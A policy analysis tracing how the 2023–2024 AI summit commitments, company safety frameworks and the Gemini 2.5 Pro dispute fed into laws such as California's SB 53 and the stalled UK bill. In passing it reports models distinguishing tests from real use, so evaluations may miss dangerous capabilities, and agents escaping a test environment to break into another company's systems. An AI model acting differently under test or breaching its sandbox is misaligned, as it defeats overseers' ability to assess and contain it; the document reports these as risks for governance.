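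An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to work out common procedures. His complaint was reasonable because the agreement set no procedures or dates, but their absence also lets a company delay access for months without clearly breaking its promise.

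### The scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest success in the table. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, an interim edition was ready for Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the project. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text and make no policy recommendations.

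The report's scope narrowed as the summits' agenda broadened. The first edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The second covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel. The New Delhi Declaration contains nothing about frontier risks, but legislators can find a good deal about them in the report, which has a foreword by a minister of the host government.

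Bengio and colleagues report two findings that bear directly on the companies' promises. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. Several developers also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Both findings would matter to anyone drafting a testing requirement. The first suggests that a law that only requires a test may achieve less than its drafters expect.

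The report's political base is narrower than its long list of contributors suggests. Every signatory of the Seoul Ministerial Statement is listed as having nominated panel members except the United States, the country with the most frontier developers. The list may be incomplete, and many Americans worked on the report as writers or advisers. The project also relies heavily on the UK government, whose AI Security Institute employs nine of the secretariat's fourteen members.

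### Thresholds without governments

The British government described the plan for risk thresholds in bolder terms than the ministers in Seoul had used. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, it wrote that the countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

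Many of the companies kept their promises, though imperfectly. The Paris statement does not include what the governments had promised. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but legislators cannot cite those.

As a result, each company has set its own thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares many of these thresholds. For biological weapons, Anthropic's policy at the time set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets its threshold at additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

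The companies clearly have the same danger in mind, but they don't quantify "significantly" or "meaningful", and they measure from different baselines. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Governments could at least have agreed on a common baseline without deciding how much risk to accept, and a statute could then have referred to that baseline.

### Eight commitments and twenty companies

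Companies made the most detailed promises of any summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which contain eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in full. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai.

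The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Under it, they promise to:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before they deploy it (I);
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they can reduce them (II);
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III);
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all (IV);
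- keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

The second outcome, accountability, has a single commitment, which is to adhere to the first five and assign people and resources to the task (VI). Under the third outcome, transparency, companies promise to publish how they implement the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit (VII). They also promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks (VIII).

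Each company promised to publish by the Paris summit a safety framework focused on severe risks. The text leaves companies some discretion. It uses "as appropriate" four times and allows them to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

A comparison of the lists shows that four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added their names to the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, though the companies may have agreed earlier.

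As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They are ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

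The number has probably not changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Z.ai still had not published a framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. The index covers nine companies, so it does not show whether 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute has published one. Bengio and colleagues also give a figure of twelve, but they count companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

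The count is lower on a stricter reading, because Commitment II requires thresholds and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Not every framework was finished by the deadline either. xAI, for example, had only a draft until August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. The Seoul summit also can't take credit for all twelve, because several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the first summit. Seoul achieved less than the count suggests, but it made a real difference by helping to turn the practice of a few companies into something outsiders expect of every frontier developer.

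### What the frameworks contain

Because a company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the content of all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it would accept in each area of risk, even if only by describing a scenario.

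Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% (subject not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

The scores are low partly because the criteria, which the researchers call aspirational, describe what a mature industry does after decades of accidents and inspections. A fairer standard is what the companies have already shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best provision from any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined score would be 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer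 or involve internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The vaguest passages often concern the most important decisions. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment. A company can also ignore or replace firmer wording. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests in July 2025, and the final version, published a month later, left them out.

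The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They graded documents, not conduct, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that writes little. They also checked whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that the company has since replaced.

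Other graders reach somewhat different results because they assess different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whose framework contains more discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute, which asked seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, puts Google DeepMind ahead, overall and on frameworks alone. Its panel gave Z.ai a D− for safety frameworks although the company has none, apparently because Chinese regulation serves some of the same purposes. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so it partly measures agreement with the institute.

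### The White House commitments

Companies made promises to the White House before the first AI summit, so there is a longer record of whether they kept them. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as security testing, watermarks and research on social risks. All seven later signed the Seoul summit commitments. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

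Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched material the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each indicator was met. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in about three quarters of the 480 cases; the whole team settled the rest. The companies scored 53% on average, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

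Companies scored highest, at 92%, on watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, but largely because those that make no audio or image models received full marks. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one fits the individual scores: eleven companies had zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two can have met only one each. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do, so the public was left to learn this mostly from other sources.

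A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. For model weights, publishing nothing may even be sensible, because a detailed account of security measures could help an attacker. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot show that a promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices simply fitted the commitments better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same objection about states.

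They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit the kind of company that signs, and require a public report, for example after six months. The Seoul text met part of this by requiring a published framework. It named no document or date for several of its other promises, including the one at issue in the best-known dispute.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

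On 25 March 2025 Google made its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, available for free as an "experimental" release. It was arguably the most capable model publicly available at the time, and Google published nothing about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a campaign group that was a party to the dispute, gives the dates of what followed. On 3 April a Google product head told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was experimental. On 9 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer questions about the UK AI Security Institute. It published a model card on 16 April, alongside a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. The card did not mention external testers until 28 April, when Google added a reference to them without giving their names.

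The government was asked in a written parliamentary question what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record, contains the minister Feryal Clark's answer of 7 July. She said she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, noted that the institute was in discussion with all the major developers, and welcomed Google's recently published framework, but she gave no assessment. The institute is part of her department, which could presumably have found out whether and when the institute had tested the model.

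Seven weeks later, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the letter on 29 August. (The article, like some others, dates the Seoul summit to February 2024; it took place in May.) The signatories objected to the delay, the thin model card and the company's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part in the tests. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the dates of the tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

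The letter's case against Google is stronger on commitment VIII than on commitment I. Commitment I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said that it had done so. It does not require publication on the day of release, and PauseAI itself claims only a breach of the commitment's spirit. On commitment VIII, Google did not explain for five months whether any government had been involved, even when journalists asked. But that commitment has no deadline either, and the August statement supplied part of the explanation. Nolan quotes nothing from the company on when the institute did its testing, though the timing matters for a promise to test before release.

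The argument about the word "deployment" matters more than the three weeks. If a company can call a free public release experimental, it can postpone every duty that begins with deployment. Companies can also dispute the word "frontier". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This is at least arguable under the Seoul definition, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

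### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Commitment IV, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, would be the hardest for a company to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar pledge before any summit took place. METR's *Published company policies* dates the policy's first version to September 2023. It set required safeguards for different levels of capability, and the company was to stop if those safeguards were not ready in time.

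In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's title gives the motive as avoiding a slowdown, and the new condition suggests the reasoning that a company that stops alone loses its position, while its rivals may build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. On this view, a pause is worthwhile only if the company is well ahead or its rivals stop too. Anthropic later took a position consistent with this view. According to the Future of Life Institute, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable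 terms.

The argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first version and already had competitors. The pledge was valuable because it applied despite that competition. If every company makes its pause depend on what the others do, none has to pause first. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges. Reviewers on its panel spoke of a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

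It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul. Signatories may change their "approaches" if they explain their reasons in public, and Anthropic made its change in a published policy. But commitment IV contains no exception for companies with close rivals, and a clause about changing approaches is a weak basis for adding one. On the more natural reading, a company that carried on above its threshold because a competitor was close behind would break the commitment. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has done this, but its policy now allows it to, and the Seoul text names no one to rule on whether that is a breach.

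### A standard to cite, or a reason to wait

Supporters of voluntary promises claim that such promises give critics a standard to cite, and the Gemini dispute is good evidence for this. Sixty parliamentarians could point to a document that Google had signed, and the company had to defend its conduct by reference to the same document. In its reply, Google also confirmed the UK institute's role, which it had not done in April. Wang and colleagues could build their scoring system only because the companies had agreed to a text. Legislators have also drawn on the promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's code of practice and new laws in California and New York now call for safety frameworks from developers.

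Critics say that these promises, like the declarations, delay law. The evidence is thinner for the promises and comes mostly from Britain. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Fourteen months later, Clark answered a question about compliance by referring to continuing discussions. In the United States, the 2023 commitments were to apply until regulation covering the same issues took effect, yet in September 2026 the White House was collecting new voluntary ones.

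As with the declarations, this does not show that the governments would have legislated without the promises. The promises may be a result of their reluctance to legislate rather than its cause, and California and New York both passed their laws within two years of the Seoul summit. The evidence so far supports the first claim better than the second, which is plausible for the United Kingdom but unproven elsewhere.

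The two claims are also compatible. In its briefing, PauseAI wanted Google held to account partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". Campaigners have a useful argument for a statute when a company visibly breaks a promise, but a minister may have grounds to wait if the company keeps it just well enough. In the Gemini case, critics could point to the text of the promise, the release date and Google's failure to answer a simple question. However, the government that had helped to obtain the promise made no official finding of a breach.

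## How summit commitments become law, and where they stall

No British statute required Google to publish a safety report, so ministers could not have fined the company even if they had found that it broke its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro. California has had such a statute since January 2026, and New York will have one from January 2027. Both contain a duty that companies first accepted as a group in Seoul, though neither mentions the summit.

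### The steps from a declaration to a duty

Before a summit promise can become law, a ministry at home has to take charge of it. The advisers who negotiated the text often move on to the next summit, so other officials have to adopt it and get it into the government's programme. Ministries have other priorities, and some ministries cease to exist. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the British department that introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill no longer exists. The culture and digital department inherited the bill and proposed 64 government amendments.

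Someone then has to write a bill that the legislature can handle. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that covered topics from frontier models to teacher training. As Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none of it had reached the floor by mid-September. The part on frontier models was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

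A legislative majority does not guarantee a law. A government with enough votes to pass its bill may never introduce it, as in Britain, and legislators who all want some law may disagree about a single clause, as in Congress. A governor or president can also veto a bill, as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did in September 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill that both chambers had passed.

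Once a law exists, a regulator needs the money and powers to enforce it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the chair of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, the equivalent of a 35% cut. Neither the commission nor the regulators for communications and data protection can stop a new AI product before its release.

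Companies and regulators also need technical standards, if only to tell which models the law covers. Governments never published the shared risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model. They do so because, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. California and South Korea set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the EU at 10<sup>25</sup>. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can calculate whether its model exceeds the threshold.

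Even after a law passes, legislators can change the date its rules take effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In June 2025, Shamir and Khullar noted in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the EU was considering postponing other parts of its AI Act. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

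### A test of influence

A law that follows a summit may have nothing to do with it. One test is whether legislators proposed the law before or after the summit, whether it refers to a summit text, and whether it imposes the same duty that the summit text describes. The table applies this test to five laws and to the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary but which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each is compared with the promise to publish safety frameworks that companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024.

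| Law or code | Proposed before or after Seoul | Reference to a summit text | Same duty to publish a framework | Months after Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before (April 2021) | Not by name, but one recital repeats words from Bletchley | No; developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | 0 to adoption, 14 to duties, 26 to enforcement |
| EU code of practice | After (drafting began September 2024) | Indirect; drafters had to consider "international approaches" | Partly; the regulator gets the framework, the public at most a summary | 14 to publication |
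| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Both (first bills in 2020, new ones from mid-2024) | No | No; developers report to a ministry | 7 to passage, 20 to start |
| California's SB 53 | After (January 2025) | No | Yes | 16 to signature, 19 to start |
| New York's RAISE Act | After (March 2025) | No | Yes | 19 to signature, 31 to start |
| Illinois's SB 315 | After | Unclear | Probably | About 24 to passage |

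None of them meets all three conditions. The EU AI Act clearly fails the timing condition. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but the member states and the European Parliament had each added some before Bletchley. Two weeks after that summit, France, Germany and Italy, which had endorsed its declaration, argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. They lost most of that argument in December 2023.

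The Act nevertheless contains the clearest trace of a summit text in any of these laws. The Bletchley signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in recital 110, where legislators list the risks that "international approaches" have identified. A recital explains a law but creates no duty. Bletchley therefore probably influenced how the EU described the risks of the largest models, but not its decision to regulate them.

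South Korea hosted the summit where companies made their promises, but its AI law surprisingly leaves out the main one, which was to publish a framework. AI bills that its legislators had worked on since 2020 lapsed when the parliament's term ended a week after the summit. The new parliament merged nineteen bills and passed the result in December 2024. The law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. It also provides for an AI safety institute, which government leaders had supported at the Seoul summit.

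California and New York come closest to showing that a summit commitment led to a law. Both acted after the Seoul summit and imposed the same duty as the commitment made there. Neither state's law cites the commitment, but that is weak evidence against its influence, since American state legislators rarely cite non-binding international texts. California's legislators, however, had the idea before the summit. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, already required developers to have a written safety protocol when a state senator introduced it in February 2024, three months before Seoul.

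Illinois's law is the hardest to assess. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trahan's office listed it with the California and New York laws as frontier safety laws that her draft would replace. The grouping suggests that the three laws impose similar duties, though Illinois could by then have copied its duties from the other two states.

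### The safety framework from company practice to statute

The duty to publish a safety framework has the best-documented route into law. It began with Anthropic's policy of September 2023. A few weeks later, just before Bletchley, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and most of them did. The Seoul commitments then set a deadline for publishing them. The EU code followed in July 2025, SB 53 in September and the RAISE Act in December.

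Before the Seoul summit, a company could drop its framework without breaking a promise. Companies made that promise at Seoul, and SB 53 makes it enforceable. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In the statute's findings, the legislature notes that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report enough.

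SB 53 made the duty law but kept the companies' discretion. A developer in California still chooses its own thresholds and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that drops a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, can therefore still comply if it publishes the change and its reasons on time. The Seoul text contains nearly the same exception. The new law mainly prevents silence and false statements, but it does not set a maximum level of risk. Its protections would have been useful in the Gemini dispute.

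The EU's legislators gave their regulator, the Commission, more power. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a company can decline to sign the EU's code of practice and try to show compliance in another way. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

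The June 2026 draft in the US Congress was based on a California statute, and the summit was at most a distant source. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish a "frontier AI framework", the term that California uses. The draft also defines catastrophic risk using California's figures of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. It adds audits every six months by licensed outside organisations and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

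### The British bill

Britain hosted the first summit and has the best-known safety institute, yet it has no law on frontier AI. At first this was deliberate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace a preference for light regulation through several Conservative governments. By 2022 the policy was to have existing regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Rishi Sunak's government kept to this policy after Bletchley and relied on voluntary access to models.

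In its June 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour won the election, but in July's King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative programme, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", while announcing more than 35 other bills. Fast Company's *The new UK Prime Minister hints at how AI will be regulated* quotes an investor, Nathan Benaich, who thought AI laboratories would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief".

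The planned bill was modest. It would have required companies to submit frontier models to government testing before release, as they had already agreed to do at Bletchley. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year. Three months later, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration.

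By mid-2025 Kyle had a new plan for a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, says the bill would also cover copyright, which the government was disputing with musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney. A bill originally meant for a handful of companies now had to wait for the technology and creative industries to reach a settlement.

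No such bill followed. Ministers had announced a consultation for late 2025, but it had not appeared by spring 2026, according to *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), a Computer Weekly opinion article that urged the government to legislate. Prime Minister Keir Starmer left office that summer. Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, succeeded him in July and had other priorities.

The subject came up again after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported similar breaches by its own models. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain might legislate if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. But the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

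A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. The committee wants a single AI regulator and obligations that rise with risk. Its bill would be much wider than the one in Labour's manifesto, because the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Not all its witnesses agreed that new law was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

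The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities. The government did not support the bill, and bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

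On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to the cyber security bill to deal with serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

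In the same speech, Narayan said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The voluntary arrangement is fragile because Britain's access under the Bletchley promise depended on the American government as well as on the companies. A British statute could not have overridden that government's decision, but it could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

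Burnham gave the latest official position on 30 November, in evidence to a committee of senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose officials believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The four principles he proposed are human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November.

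Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. Ten days earlier, the government had responded to the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators. In early December, there was still no timetable for a bill.

This is the best evidence so far for the critics' claim that declarations delay law. A government that promised binding rules in 2024 is now waiting for a summit text due more than three years after that promise, and the Compact will need the agreement of a US president who has dismissed international guardrails. But ministers had already delayed for two years for other reasons, so the Compact may only be the latest reason. Burnham also accepted that governments might have to act before the summit.

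### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Congress has spent much of its effort on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a large budget bill, and a later attempt to pass pre-emption through the annual defence bill also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan to attach pre-emption to popular bills on children's online safety.

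President Trump has meanwhile tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws.

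The pressure may work even if EPIC is right. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The law had other critics, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive, but a state can avoid the cost and risk of a court case by changing its law.

Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable practical argument, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train a different one for each state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork" that could hold back American companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The argument is stronger for rules about building models than for rules about using them. It is weaker for rules that require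 published frameworks, because a company can write one document that satisfies the strictest state.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have accepted federal duties. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

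The Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new version would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. New York, for example, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days unless there was an imminent danger. New York could keep its limit if the 15-day rule were a federal minimum standard, but not if it were the strictest rule a state could impose. It is harder to tell which law is more protective when one has shorter deadlines and the other has stronger audits, and someone would have to decide.

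*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Without him, she would have trouble in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats but usually need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto the result. Yet there is considerable agreement on the duties themselves. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. The dispute over the states is holding up rules that might otherwise pass.

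### Why governments delay

Legislatures have crowded calendars, but a shortage of time explains a delay of months better than one of more than two years. Ministers often blame a lack of parliamentary time, and LabourList gave "competing priorities" as the reason for the British delay. But a government decides which bills get time, and Britain found time for dozens of other bills, including a cyber security bill that ministers were willing to expand. Time is a more serious constraint in Congress, where bills lapse if they do not pass by the end of a two-year term.

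Uncertain evidence is a better reason, since the experts admit to it, but governments facing the same uncertainty acted differently. California's legislators had no better evidence than Britain's in 2025, and they chose a law that would produce more evidence. British ministers grew more worried in 2026 but were no more willing to set a date.

The fear of losing investment fits the British record more closely. Britain delayed its planned bill in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office and in the same month that it declined to sign the Paris statement. Mediafax also links the delay to a wish not to deter investors. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's large market and America's direct influence over the companies, so a developer could more easily withhold a product there. Still, the evidence for ministers' motives comes largely from anonymous sources. Jackson cites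 a Microsoft estimate that a five-year delay in adopting AI could cost Britain over £150 billion, but that estimate doesn't measure the effect of the bill, which was about testing a few models.

California complicates this explanation because it had more AI companies to lose than anywhere else and legislated anyway. Perhaps the risk of losing them was smaller because they already have their staff and offices there, while Britain is trying to attract developers. SB 53 also required little that the leading companies were not already doing.

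Competition with China matters most in Washington. Trump has made winning the AI race a national priority, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes, and his allies fear that rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. This is a serious objection to a compulsory pause or a long approval process, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish and follow a safety plan, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. China also has binding rules on generative AI.

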